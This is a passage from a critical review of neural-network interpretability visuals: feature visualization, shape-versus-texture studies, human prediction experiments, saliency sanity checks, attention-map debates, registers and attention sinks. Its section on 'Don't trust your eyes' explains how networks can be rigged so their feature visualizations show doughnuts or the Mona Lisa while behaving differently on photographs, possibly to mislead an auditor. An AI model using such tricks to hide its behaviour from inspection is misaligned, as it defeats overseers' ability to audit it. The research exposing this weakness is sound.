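When Olah and colleagues ran the search on a real network without further restrictions, they got noise and fine repeating patterns that activated the neuron strongly but looked like nothing in a photograph. They therefore used regularization, meaning restrictions that steer the search toward natural-looking images. One kind blurs the image at each round or penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels, which removes noise but also discourages genuine edges. Another shifts, rotates and rescales the image at random before each round, so that only patterns that still activate the neuron after these small changes can build up. A stronger kind uses a second model that has learned what photographs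 look like. This gives the most realistic images, but Olah and colleagues warn that it may be unclear which parts come from the network under study and which from the second model.

For their own images, they used random movements, such as rotations of up to 5 degrees. They also changed how the program measures the distance between two images, which slowed the growth of fine patterns. They were not certain whether this change only sped up the search or also affected the final image.

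Instead of generating an image, a researcher could look through ImageNet for photographs that activate a neuron. Olah and colleagues preferred generated images because photographs mix the cause of an activation with whatever usually accompanies it. If a neuron responds to dogs' eyes, its top photographs will also contain noses and ears, while a generated image should contain only what activates the neuron. They acknowledged that photographs have the advantage of being varied and can show moderate activations as well as extreme ones.

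### Edges, textures, patterns, parts, objects

Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), which announced the article, showed five grids of images in a row, labelled Edges, Textures, Patterns, Parts and Objects. The accompanying text said that GoogLeNet gradually builds up abstractions, and that "first it detects edges, then it uses those edges to detect textures", and so on up to parts of objects. Google repeated the account in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), where the sequence ends with ears, snouts, heads and legs. A figure in the textbook chapter *Learned Features* arranges images from the article in the same order, from simple to abstract.

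The account is older than these images. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) call it the shape hypothesis and find it in two review articles from 2015. One of the articles described middle layers as recognizing parts of familiar objects and later layers as combining those parts. The row of images made this hypothesis look like a direct observation.

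The text beside the row overstates what the images show. Each image comes from a separate search on one neuron. Together they can show that neurons in later layers respond to more elaborate patterns, but not that the network builds wheels out of edges or relies on the wheels to recognize a car.

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether networks rely on shape or texture when the two conflict. They combined 160 photographs of objects with 48 textures to make 1,280 images, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, and had people and networks sort them into 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9 per cent of the time. GoogLeNet, the network used to make the famous row of images, chose it 31.2 per cent of the time, and three other networks chose it between 17.2 and 42.9 per cent.

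Changing the training images can reverse this preference without changing the architecture. Geirhos and colleagues also trained another common network, ResNet-50, on photographs that a program had repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer helped. The network went from choosing by shape 22 per cent of the time to 81 per cent, but its architecture diagram would be the same before and after. They also tested a modified ResNet-50 that could only combine information within patches of 9 by 9 pixels. It still had the right category among its five best guesses for 70 per cent of ordinary ImageNet photographs, so a network can evidently do much of this task without assembling whole objects.

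Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the conclusion about texture. They point out that the texture in the mixed images covers the background as well as the object, which strengthens the texture cue, and that people answered by clicking on icons shaped like the objects. They removed one kind of information at a time instead of mixing cues. A ResNet-50 with standard training kept 80 per cent of its accuracy after a filter smoothed away texture. It kept 83 per cent when they cut each image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the tiles, but only 28 per cent with a 6-by-6 grid, compared with 76 per cent for people. They conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, the form of small parts. A ResNet-50 with a more modern training recipe kept 62 per cent on the 6-by-6 grid, so this reliance also depends on training. *On the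 Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) adds examples of mixed images in which the shape and texture cues are ambiguous.

So it is still unclear whether these older networks relied more on textures or on small parts. Both sets of results count against the last step in the row, from parts to whole objects, because a network that does nearly as well on nine shuffled tiles cannot depend much on an object's outline. The images could still be accurate, since a network could have neurons that respond to snouts and yet classify an animal by its fur.

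### Several images for one neuron

Searching for an image that strongly activates a neuron normally returns one image, which can hide something else the neuron responds to. For example, a neuron's activation might be the larger of two scores, one for cat faces and one for cars. If the starting noise scores 0.02 for cats and 0.01 for cars, only changes that make the image more catlike will raise the activation. The search then produces a cat, with no sign that the neuron also responds to cars.

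Olah and colleagues generated several images at once and added a penalty for similarity between them. For one neuron, a single generated image had looked like the top of a dog's head, with two eyes. Some of the varied images had no eyes, and the neuron turned out to respond mostly to the texture of fur. The photographs that activated it included one of a spoon similar to fur in colour and texture. For another neuron, the varied images showed several kinds of ball, which form a coherent category, but the images for a neuron in a later layer showed cats, foxes and cars.

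Some neurons respond to several unrelated things. "Feature Visualization" cites such neurons as evidence that "neurons are not necessarily the right semantic units for understanding neural nets". Researchers now call these neurons polysemantic and usually explain them by superposition. Many researchers now study the directions that sparse autoencoders find instead of individual neurons.

The new way of drawing showed the problem clearly, but it may not be the only reason for what followed. Photographs could have revealed the same mixture, since a neuron's top photographs can include both cats and cars. Doubts about single neurons also predated it. The researchers who popularized the layered graph in 1986 had argued for distributed representation, and Olah and colleagues cite a 2013 finding by Szegedy and others that random directions seemed as meaningful as single neurons. The penalty can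 also introduce things unrelated to the neuron, such as stray eyes, so the varied images still need checking against photographs.

The search can target a combination of neurons as well as a single one. In the two-pixel network, neurons A and B add up to twice the left brightness, so a search for an image that raises their sum would brighten the left pixel and leave the right one unchanged. The result would be a good picture of a feature that has no neuron of its own. Olah and colleagues tried random directions in GoogLeNet and found that many looked interpretable, though fewer than among single neurons. They admitted they had almost no clue how to choose meaningful directions. Each neuron already has a number and a place in the diagram, which may help explain why people kept making pictures of neurons.

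### Human expectations in the image

Regularization makes the images legible, but it also adds something that did not come from the neuron. Offert (2017), in *I know it when I see it*, calls this "pre-interpretation". Offert argues that an internal state of a network need not correspond to any human concept. When researchers push the search toward natural images, they express that state in terms of things people already recognize, and viewers then take their recognition as a discovery about the network.

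Offert's main example is a project by Gabriel Goh, who generated images for a Yahoo network that detects pornography. The images the network rated least pornographic looked pastoral, with hills and streams. Goh concluded that Yahoo had probably trained the network with landscapes as examples of harmless pictures. For Offert, this shows how a vague category ("not pornography") becomes a specific one that reflects somebody's taste.

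The example doesn't fit the argument about regularization well, because the human choice here was probably in the training data. If Goh was right, the images revealed something true and unexpected about the network. But Goh's method used a second model to generate natural-looking images, so some of the scenery may have come from that model, and it is impossible to tell from the images alone how much did. Offert recommends showing many images rather than one, an approach that also revealed the neuron that responds to cats, foxes and cars.

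Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat the same difficulty mathematically. In their analysis, generated images can drift away from anything natural, while a list of top photographs depends on where the researcher puts the cut-off. For rare features, many of the listed photographs may lie just above it, so that a slightly different cut-off would replace them. They propose drawing images *x* from the distribution

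q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β s(x)),

where p(x) is how common the image is among natural images, s(x) is the activation it causes, and β sets how much activation counts. With β = 1, if two images are equally common and have activations of 1 and 3, the second appears e² ≈ 7.4 times as often. The weaker image still appears, whereas a search for the maximum would never return it. But p(x) has to come from a model of natural images, so this method also needs a prior idea of what an image should look like. Zhou and colleagues state this requirement openly in the formula and can vary its strength.

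### What people learn from the images

If the images explain a neuron, people who have seen them should be able to predict what else will activate it. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this with GoogLeNet in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron and nine that had the opposite effect, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. In one condition, the example images were synthetic, made with Olah and colleagues' method. In another, they were photographs, which the experimenters included only as a baseline.

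In the first experiment, with ten participants, people chose correctly 82 per cent of the time with synthetic images and 92 per cent with photographs. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and participants who saw no examples did little better. In a second experiment, with 23 participants, the scores were 72 per cent for synthetic images and 91 per cent for photographs. When participants saw only one strongly activating image, as in many publications, the scores fell to about 65 per cent for synthetic images and 73 per cent for photographs.

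The test consists of photographs, which might give photographs an unfair advantage as explanations. Borowski and colleagues defend this choice because researchers mainly want to explain how networks handle natural images. People who knew about convolutional networks did no better than those who did not. Scores were slightly higher on neurons that Olah and colleagues had picked out as especially interpretable than on random ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

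The experiment made the task easier with both kinds of image, because one test photograph came from the top of the neuron's activation range and the other from the bottom. It also did not test Olah and colleagues' claim that generated images separate causes from things that accompany them. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They made two copies of a photograph and covered part of each with a square, placed to reduce the neuron's activation as much as possible in one copy and as little as possible in the other. Participants had to say which copy activated the neuron more. Someone who knows that a neuron responds to eyes and not to whole faces should do well.

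Online participants were right 67 per cent of the time whether they saw synthetic images, photographs or a mixture of both, and 60 per cent of the time with no example images. Always choosing the copy with the photograph's main object left uncovered would have scored 63 per cent. The first two experimenters took the test themselves and scored 69 per cent with synthetic images and 73 per cent with photographs, so carelessness among online workers does not explain the low scores. Synthetic images helped a little, but no more than photographs, on the task where they should have had the clearest advantage.

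Most of this work used GoogLeNet, so Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the choice between two photographs for nine networks, with more than 1,900 participants, in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. Photographs helped participants more than synthetic images did for every network on which they tried both. Newer and larger networks were no easier to understand than GoogLeNet. The comparison may slightly favour GoogLeNet for synthetic images, because researchers had developed the method for making them largely on that network.

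They then made the task harder by choosing test photographs that produced less extreme activations. When people had studied example photographs, their scores dropped sharply even if the test photographs came from the 99th percentile of the neuron's activation range. When they had studied synthetic images, their scores on the harder task fell close to chance. People had apparently learned to recognize the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly without learning how it responds to other inputs. This fits the two-pixel case, where the picture for A shows only the pair 10 and 0.

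Even the higher scores may overstate how well participants understood the neurons. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the range, which reveal almost nothing about the neuron. Participants should then have had to guess, but they chose correctly 60 per cent of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for a vision transformer, because they could still use the images from the bottom of the range to rule out the wrong answer. In the earlier study, ResNet-50 had scored 83 per cent and the transformer 80. Allowing for this advantage, which differed in size between networks, reversed their order.

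Colin and colleagues replaced the two-way choice with two tasks. In one, participants clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to appear. In the other, they described the feature in their own words. The features were directions from sparse autoencoders instead of neurons. For each feature, participants saw a synthetic image, nine photographs and nine heat maps. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people on six vision transformers.

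On the clicking task, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, typical scores ranged from 71 for the model DINOv2 to 86 for an ordinary classifier. People can therefore often locate a feature, although the scoring relied on a heat map to define its true location. For naming, Colin and colleagues measured how well each description matched the photographs and how far people's descriptions agreed. DINOv2 did poorly on both measures, with the lowest agreement of the six models. Yet participants were more confident about its features than about any other model's, so their confidence was a poor guide to whether they had understood. Because everyone saw all three kinds of picture together, the experiment cannot show which kind produced the confidence.

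### When the image and the behaviour come apart

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, asked whether someone could build a network whose images are simply wrong. They added a few neurons to GoogLeNet so that one of them, A, would respond to feathers in photographs but produce a picture of a doughnut. The additions use an existing feather neuron F, an existing doughnut neuron D, and a small classifier E that gives 1 for a photograph and 0 for noise or a synthetic image. With *k* as a large constant, the arrangement amounts to

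A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F − k(1 − E)).

Suppose D is 5, F is 8 and k is 1,000. For a photograph, E is 1, so the first term is max(0, −995) = 0 and the second is 8, which means A matches the feather neuron. For noise, E is 0, so the first term is 5 and the second is 0. The search starts from noise, so it moves toward an image of doughnuts, which never looks enough like a photograph for E to change to 1. The same method also made neurons display the *Mona Lisa*. Altering every neuron in the last layer reduced the network's accuracy on ImageNet only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent.

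Geirhos and colleagues also found a way to manipulate a neuron's picture without a classifier. Synthetic images usually activate a neuron far more strongly than any photograph does, so the researchers added components that stay inactive until the activation exceeds the level photographs reach. All 512 neurons in one layer of a ResNet-50 then produced almost the same picture, with no change in the network's accuracy. A company could in principle use such tricks to mislead an auditor, though Geirhos and colleagues say this may rarely be plausible. They present the altered networks mainly as proof that a neuron's picture can be independent of its behaviour on photographs.

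They then looked for the same separation in an ordinary GoogLeNet. Each neuron in the last layer corresponds to a known category, such as "cat", so a good synthetic image for the cat neuron should activate much the same neurons in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. They compared the two patterns of activation at every layer, on a scale where 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same category and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different categories. The synthetic images scored close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network, so their activations resembled those of cat photographs little more than the activations of pizza photographs do. The similarity rose only in the last third.

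Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. That is a strong conclusion to draw from this test. They accept that a cat image in unnatural colours could reasonably differ from a photograph in the earliest layers, but they expect the middle layers to match. More importantly, they tested pictures of last-layer neurons, whereas the row from edges to objects consists mostly of pictures of neurons in earlier layers. Those neurons have fewer layers between them and the input, so pictures of them might do better on the test.

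Their third argument is a proof. They treat a neuron as a function f that gives each image an activation between 0 and 1, and assume that feature visualization works perfectly. A researcher then knows which images produce the highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are. For any other image, the researcher could guess the midpoint of the two values and never be off by more than half the range between them. They prove that no method of reading the pictures can guarantee a smaller error, even if the researcher also knows that f is a neural network.

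Two neurons can have the same minimum and maximum images and still respond differently to other images. For an image with a single pixel, one neuron might stay near 0 until the pixel is almost white and then rise sharply to 1. Another might rise sharply as soon as the pixel is no longer black and then stay near 1. Both have their minimum at black and their maximum at white, so their pictures are identical, but for a grey pixel the first gives nearly 0 and the second nearly 1. A second theorem shows that the researcher cannot even be sure whether a neuron's response to a new image is closer to the top or the bottom of its range. Guarantees require much stronger knowledge of the function, for example that it has a single input and its graph is a straight line.

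This worst-case result is compatible with the 82 per cent that participants achieved, because trained networks may behave more regularly than the functions in the proof. But people who draw conclusions from the images are relying on that regularity, and the images give no evidence of it.

One can defend the images as a way to form hypotheses, not to confirm them. Olah and colleagues used them this way in 2017, when they guessed from a varied set of images that a neuron responded to fur and then checked the guess against photographs. They also wrote that feature visualization by itself would never give a completely satisfactory understanding. Geirhos and colleagues, who criticize the method, still recommend it on their paper's poster for exploration and for generating hypotheses.

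The defence is sound but incomplete, because a tool for generating hypotheses can still do harm if it keeps leading researchers to the same kind of hypothesis. An image of a single neuron makes the neuron seem to stand for some visible thing, and regularization makes that thing look more like an object in a photograph. The experiments above measured whether people could predict activations, but did not compare the hypotheses that researchers form from synthetic images with those they form from photographs.

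### Pages of text examples

Feature visualization is hard to apply to language models because it relies on gradual changes, such as making a pixel slightly brighter, and there is no text partway between two words. Researchers therefore usually run a large collection of text through the model and list the passages that activate a neuron or feature most strongly. If the strongest activations fall on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", they might call it a mathematics feature. If the words are "freind", "adress" and "recieve", they might conclude that it detects spelling mistakes. Both examples come from Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*.

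A list like this shares the main weakness of the images, because it shows only the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly. In the earlier network for food and questions, a page for neuron 1 would leave out statements about food and questions about other topics, which activate it half as strongly as questions about food.

The list also depends on the dataset the examples come from. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues showed that the sentences that most activated a neuron in the language model BERT could seem to share one simple concept, while sentences from a different dataset could suggest another. They found the same for directions in activation space. They attributed the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to each dataset covering only a narrow slice of possible English sentences. Someone who sees a single page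 of examples can't notice the problem, because all of them seem to fit the same concept. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended testing an interpretation on several datasets.

These pages have become a standard way to present features. The website Neuronpedia has a dashboard for each feature, with examples that activate it, a short explanation and scores for how well the explanation fits. A sparse autoencoder typically has between 16,384 and 262,144 features, too many for most people to explain by hand, so researchers have a language model write the explanations from the examples. Often a language model scores them too. Kim and colleagues point out that neither step can be checked against an independent answer.

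DECODE is their tool for finding out what went wrong when a label is bad. It collects explanations from three language models and scores from three metrics, and treats agreement among them as a sign of reliability. Agreement may also come from shared biases, which is why a person still makes the judgement. The user sorts features into five categories:

| Category | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| Well explained | Nothing; the explanation fits the examples |
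| Missed syntax | The explanation leaves out a shared surface pattern, such as a word ending |
| Missed context | The explanation leaves out a shared topic, domain or tone |
| Noisy activation | The examples have no coherent pattern to explain |
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept at an arbitrary boundary |

A low score alone does not show whether the explanation missed a pattern, such as a word ending, or the feature's examples have nothing in common. A researcher can ask for a better explanation in the first case, but that won't help in the second. Because inspecting thousands of features one by one is impractical, DECODE learns from the user's first judgements, suggests which features to look at next and labels the rest automatically. Three experts took part in a case study on a set of 16,384 features.

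Incoherent splitting, in which related words are divided among features with no principle behind the division, is the hardest failure to detect from a page of examples. For instance, one feature might respond to "integral" and "algebra" and another to "derivative" and "geometry". Each page on its own looks like a clean mathematics feature. Neither page lists the mathematical words that failed to activate its feature, so a reader would not suspect that any were missing. DECODE has users compare the examples for similar features in pairs before they judge any explanation.

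## Heat maps over pixels and words

A heat map colours the parts of a single input that supposedly mattered to the network's answer, whereas a page of top examples summarizes how a neuron behaves over a whole dataset. Saliency maps colour each pixel by its calculated influence on the output, and attention maps colour each word or image patch by the weight that an attention head gives it.

The simplest saliency map uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as one pixel gets brighter. In the two-pixel network, the output is 2A + B. When the left pixel is brighter, this equals three times the left brightness minus the right brightness, so the gradient is 3 for the left pixel and −1 for the right. If the map ignores signs, as many do, the left pixel is three times as bright as the right in the map. An attention map needs no extra calculation, because the network already computes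 the attention weights. In the earlier example, the head's map for "it" would colour "dog" strongly, for its weight of 0.9, and "ball" faintly, for its weight of 0.1.

Suppose a network labels a photograph "junco", a kind of bird, and the saliency map is bright on the bird and dark elsewhere. The map shows only a location, and the viewer supplies the reason. A network that relied on the beak, the feathers or just the outline could produce a similar patch. The map still looks like an explanation because a person asked to justify the label would point to the same place. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues warn in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) that viewers risk confirmation bias when they read highlighted edges as an explanation. They also note that visual appeal had often guided the design of saliency methods, so researchers may have been choosing methods because their maps looked like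 explanations.

### Maps of a network that has learned nothing

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test of saliency maps that does not depend on how convincing the maps look. They drew maps for a photograph of a junco using Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet. They then replaced the network's weights with random numbers, block by block from the output to the input, and redrew the maps after each step until no trained weights remained. A network with random weights has learned nothing about birds, so if its map matches the trained network's map, the map cannot explain what the trained network learned.

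The gradient passes this test in the two-pixel network. Replacing the output weights 2 and 1 with −1 and 0.5 changes the gradient from 3 and −1 to −0.5 and 1.5, and the right pixel becomes the brighter one on the map. On Inception v3, the methods differed:

| Method | How it makes the map | After randomizing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Effect of a slight change in each pixel | Map changes |
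| GradCAM | Last convolutional layer's activations, weighted by their average gradients | Map changes |
| Gradient × input | Gradient times the pixel's value | Signs change, bird stays visible |
| Integrated gradients | Average gradient between a blank image and the photograph, times the difference between the two | Signs change, bird stays visible |
| Guided backpropagation | Gradient, with negative values discarded on the way back through the layers | Almost no change |
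| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM times guided backpropagation | Almost no change |

The bird stays visible in the two middle methods because they multiply by the photograph's pixel values. With brightnesses of 3 and 0 in the two-pixel network, gradient × input gives 9 and 0 before the weights change and −1.5 and 0 afterward. A map that ignores signs shows a bright left pixel and a black right one both times, even though the left value has changed sign. When Adebayo and colleagues kept the signs on Inception v3, the correlation between the old and new maps fell to about zero almost at once, but it did not when they dropped the signs. A colour scheme that ignores signs can therefore hide the fact that a map no longer reflects the trained network.

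They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorized their training images, matching the shuffled labels more than 95 per cent of the time, but could only guess on new ones. For a handwritten zero, guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, so a viewer would have no reason to suspect that the network could not recognize zeros.

Some of the maps also looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network. Adebayo and colleagues explained the resemblance for a network with a single convolutional layer that replaces negative values with zero. The gradient at a pixel depends on which of the filter's outputs around it are positive. Within a patch of even colour, the pattern of positive outputs is the same everywhere, so the gradient is too. Both change at an edge,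 so the outline appears on the map even if the filter is random. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes part of the result. It reports tests on images that contain several objects, only one of which determines the label. Guided backpropagation passed these tests because its maps highlighted the relevant object for the trained network and looked different for a random network. The outcome of the original test therefore depends on the images. In a photograph with one prominent bird, a useful map and a mere outline may be hard to tell apart. This is a reason not to discard guided backpropagation entirely, but it does not help someone interpret a single map of such a photograph.

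Passing the test shows only that a map depends on the weights, not that the map is right. Researchers still sometimes conclude that it is right. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to a new kind of network, finds that the maps change when the weights do, and infers that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees".

### Is attention an explanation?

Attention maps seemed to avoid these difficulties, since the weights are part of the network's own calculation. In 2019 Jesse Vig released BertViz, a tool that draws these maps for transformers. It shows the text twice, side by side, with lines from each word on the left to the words on the right that a head gives weight to. Heavier lines mean larger weights. *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (2019) uses BertViz to show a head in the language model GPT-2 that mostly gives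 weight to the previous word. In *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* (2019), Vig wrote that people can better interpret a model's decisions if they see which parts of the input it gives weight to.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, list papers that claim attention explains a model's predictions, and acknowledge that one of the pair had made the claim too. This is good evidence that many researchers read attention heat maps as explanations, although the word "attention" may have encouraged them as much as the colours did.

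Jain and Wallace tested the assumption on bidirectional LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word in both directions. An attention layer then takes a weighted average of the activations at all the words, and the network bases its answer on that average. One network gave a film review a score of 0.01, meaning almost certainly negative. Its attention map highlighted "waste", from "what a waste of time", which looks like a good reason for the score. Jain and Wallace kept everything else fixed and searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that would barely change the score. They found a set that highlighted "was" and still gave a score of 0.01. Shuffling the original weights among the words typically moved the score by only 0.006.

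Jain and Wallace found similar alternatives for many texts in all their datasets. The weights also agreed only weakly with the gradient. On film reviews the average rank correlation was 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with about 0.65 for a simpler network that handled each word separately before averaging. They attribute the weak agreement to the way an LSTM mixes information across words. By the time the attention layer uses the activation at "was", it may contain information about the whole review. The weight applies to this mixture, but the map colours the printed word. The later layers of a transformer have the same problem, because earlier heads have already copied information between positions.

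Hospital records of patients with diabetes were an exception. A few words in them gave strong evidence of the diagnosis, and moving weight away from those words changed the output.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that Jain and Wallace had given themselves too much freedom. A network computes its attention weights with parts trained together with the rest of the network, but Jain and Wallace detached the weights from those parts and searched for new weights separately for each text. A review of 179 words has 179 weights to adjust and only one score to preserve, so it is unsurprising that another combination works. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention could provide an explanation, even if not the only one.

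Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the tasks needed attention by giving every word the same weight. On two sets of news articles, F1 scores (a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect) barely changed, falling from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. They dropped these datasets because shuffling weights that the network doesn't need reveals little about attention. They then trained the same network eight times from different random starting points. For records without diabetes, the attention maps varied a good deal between runs, which makes the differences Jain and Wallace had found less remarkable.

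Next, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole networks to match the original's predictions on every text while using different attention weights. This worked for film reviews, where one such network had an F1 score of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original, and its attention weights differed from the original's by 0.405 out of a maximum of about 0.69. But the alternative weights were less useful to a simple model that looked at each word in isolation. That model scored 0.700 with weights from a strongly divergent network, 0.905 with the original weights, and 0.863 with equal weights for every word.

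As Jain and Wallace claimed, more than one attention map can fit a given prediction. The original map is still not arbitrary, because the words its weights pick out are also useful to a different model. Both papers studied LSTMs on classification tasks, and neither measured how people use the maps.

### Plausible and faithful

Some of the disagreement was about the meaning of "explanation". In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate two properties that researchers had often conflated. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its decision. The film review map with "waste" highlighted is highly plausible, but people cannot judge its faithfulness just by looking at it, because they would already need to know how the model worked, and anyone who knew that would not need the map.

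A heat map can help people even when it is unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the better-looking maps and would make better decisions, even though none of the maps would show how the model reasoned.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) treat a heat map as a claim that some parts of the input mattered more than others. Researchers can test the claim by erasing the highlighted words, which should change the output, and then by erasing the others, which should not. The test assumes that each part contributes independently, which is not true of a phrase like "not bad". Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail on some inputs, because an explanation is simpler than the model, and they ask researchers to measure how faithful a method is on a given task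 instead of looking for a single counterexample. There was still no agreed measure six years later, when *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) described faithfulness as an open validation problem, in which different tests rely on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) proposed using saliency methods to find which words mattered, since they are designed for that purpose. That is reasonable, but the randomization test shows that a saliency method also needs checking before use.

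The evidence on how much heat maps persuade people is mixed. Jacovi and Goldberg cite a 2019 study by Kaur and colleagues in which even experts trusted explanations too readily. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, tested whether attention maps increased people's trust in a model and reliance on it, using only tasks where attention weights agreed well with other measures of importance. They concluded that the maps were not suitable for this purpose. Heat maps, like brain images, may be less persuasive than their critics assume.

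According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026), the dispute moved the field from looking at attention to intervening on it, for example by switching off one head and measuring the loss in accuracy. The paper presents the early experiments of this kind, by Michel and colleagues, as an application of Jacovi and Goldberg's ideas. But Michel and colleagues published in 2019, the year of the dispute and a year before Jacovi and Goldberg. The criticism of heat maps probably made interventions more attractive, but it cannot have been their only source.

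### A large weight on a short vector

An attention map also leaves out the value vectors. A head multiplies each word's weight by a value vector, the list of numbers it would copy from that word, and adds up the results. Suppose one word has a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.01 (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), while another has a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 1. The first word adds a vector of length 0.009 to the result and the second adds one of length 0.1, even though the map gives the first word nine times the weight.

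| | Weight | Length of vector | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First word | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| Second word | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

The map colours the first word nine times as strongly, but the second word contributes about eleven times as much.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured both factors in BERT, using 992 Wikipedia passages. Earlier studies had found that many heads give very large weights to punctuation and to a special marker that separates passages, which seemed odd because these carry little meaning. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the vectors at these places were short, so the marker contributed little despite its weight. Heads that gave the marker more weight tended to have shorter vectors there (a rank correlation of −0.69). Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones.

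The numbers in the table are extreme compared with those for ordinary words. For ordinary words, the vectors' lengths within a head typically ranged from 0.78 to 1.22 times their average, and length was almost uncorrelated with weight. An attention map is therefore most misleading for the words that stand out on it without an obvious reason. In a translation system, multiplying the weights by the vectors' lengths also matched German words to their English translations better than using the weights alone.

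This correction still does not establish importance, because two long vectors can point in opposite directions and cancel out, or later layers may ignore what the head copied. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) notes that attention indicates where information may be routed, but not always what the information is or whether the prediction depends on it.

### Bright spots in the background

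The maps described so far misled people by looking sensible, but two useful discoveries came from maps that didn't. The first concerned vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and process them the way a language model processes words. Researchers call both patches and parts of words tokens.

The attention maps of DINO, a vision transformer, followed the outlines of objects. A program called LOST used DINO's activations to find objects in photographs without labels. DINO's successor, DINOv2, did well on other tasks that depend on local detail, but LOST worked poorly with it. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) investigated this in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* and found isolated bright spots in plain background areas of DINOv2's maps. Two other well-known vision transformers had them too, so DINO was the exception.

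The spots coincided with tokens whose final activation vectors were roughly ten times as long as the others. Most vectors had lengths between 0 and 100, but 2.37 per cent exceeded 150. These outliers appeared around layer 15 of 40, only after a third of training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes. They tended to occur in patches that looked much like their neighbours.

To find out what the outliers contained, Darcet and colleagues trained simple classifiers, each of which received the activation of a single token:

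| What the classifier had to predict | From an ordinary token | From an outlier |
|---|---|---|
| The token's position in the image | 41.7% correct | 22.8% correct |
| The type of aircraft in the image | 17.1% correct | 79.1% correct |
| The model of car in the image | 10.8% correct | 85.2% correct |

The outliers held less information about their own patch and much more about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues proposed that a large network learns which patches are redundant and reuses their tokens as storage. If so, it should stop doing this when it has other storage. They retrained the networks with a few extra tokens, called registers, which correspond to no part of the image and which the network discards at the end. The outliers disappeared from the patches, and the very long activations appeared in the registers instead. In a version with one register, a classifier identified the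 aircraft from it 71.1 per cent of the time, close to the 73.3 per cent from outliers in the version without registers.

With registers, the share of images in which LOST located an object on a standard test rose from 35.3 to 55.4 per cent for DINOv2, although the original DINO had reached 61.9. For OpenCLIP, another of the networks, the share fell from 38.8 to 37.1 per cent. LOST used OpenCLIP's value vectors, and Darcet and colleagues found no spots in a map of these, even without registers. They did find spots in maps of the activations that determine a head's attention in the same network. Whether a researcher noticed the anomaly could therefore depend on which activations they mapped.

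Later work supports the remedy more clearly than the explanation. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) reports that researchers can add a register to a trained network without retraining it, by giving the register the activations of certain "register neurons". A single token constructed this way reproduced most of the effect of four trained registers, with a similarity of 0.834 out of 1. This suggests that registers may mainly hold large activations rather than store a summary of the image. *ViT-5* (2026) includes four registers by default. It also presents its clearer attention maps as a sign of better spatial understanding, which again treats a tidy map as an explanation.

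### The first word

The second discovery came from language models. A model stores numbers for every token in a conversation so that its heads can use them later, and in a long conversation these fill up the memory. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) found that keeping only the most recent tokens works until the first tokens of the text drop out. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between. When Llama-2-13B read a long book, its perplexity was 5,158 if it kept the latest 1,024 tokens, but 5.40 if it kept the first four and the latest 1,020.

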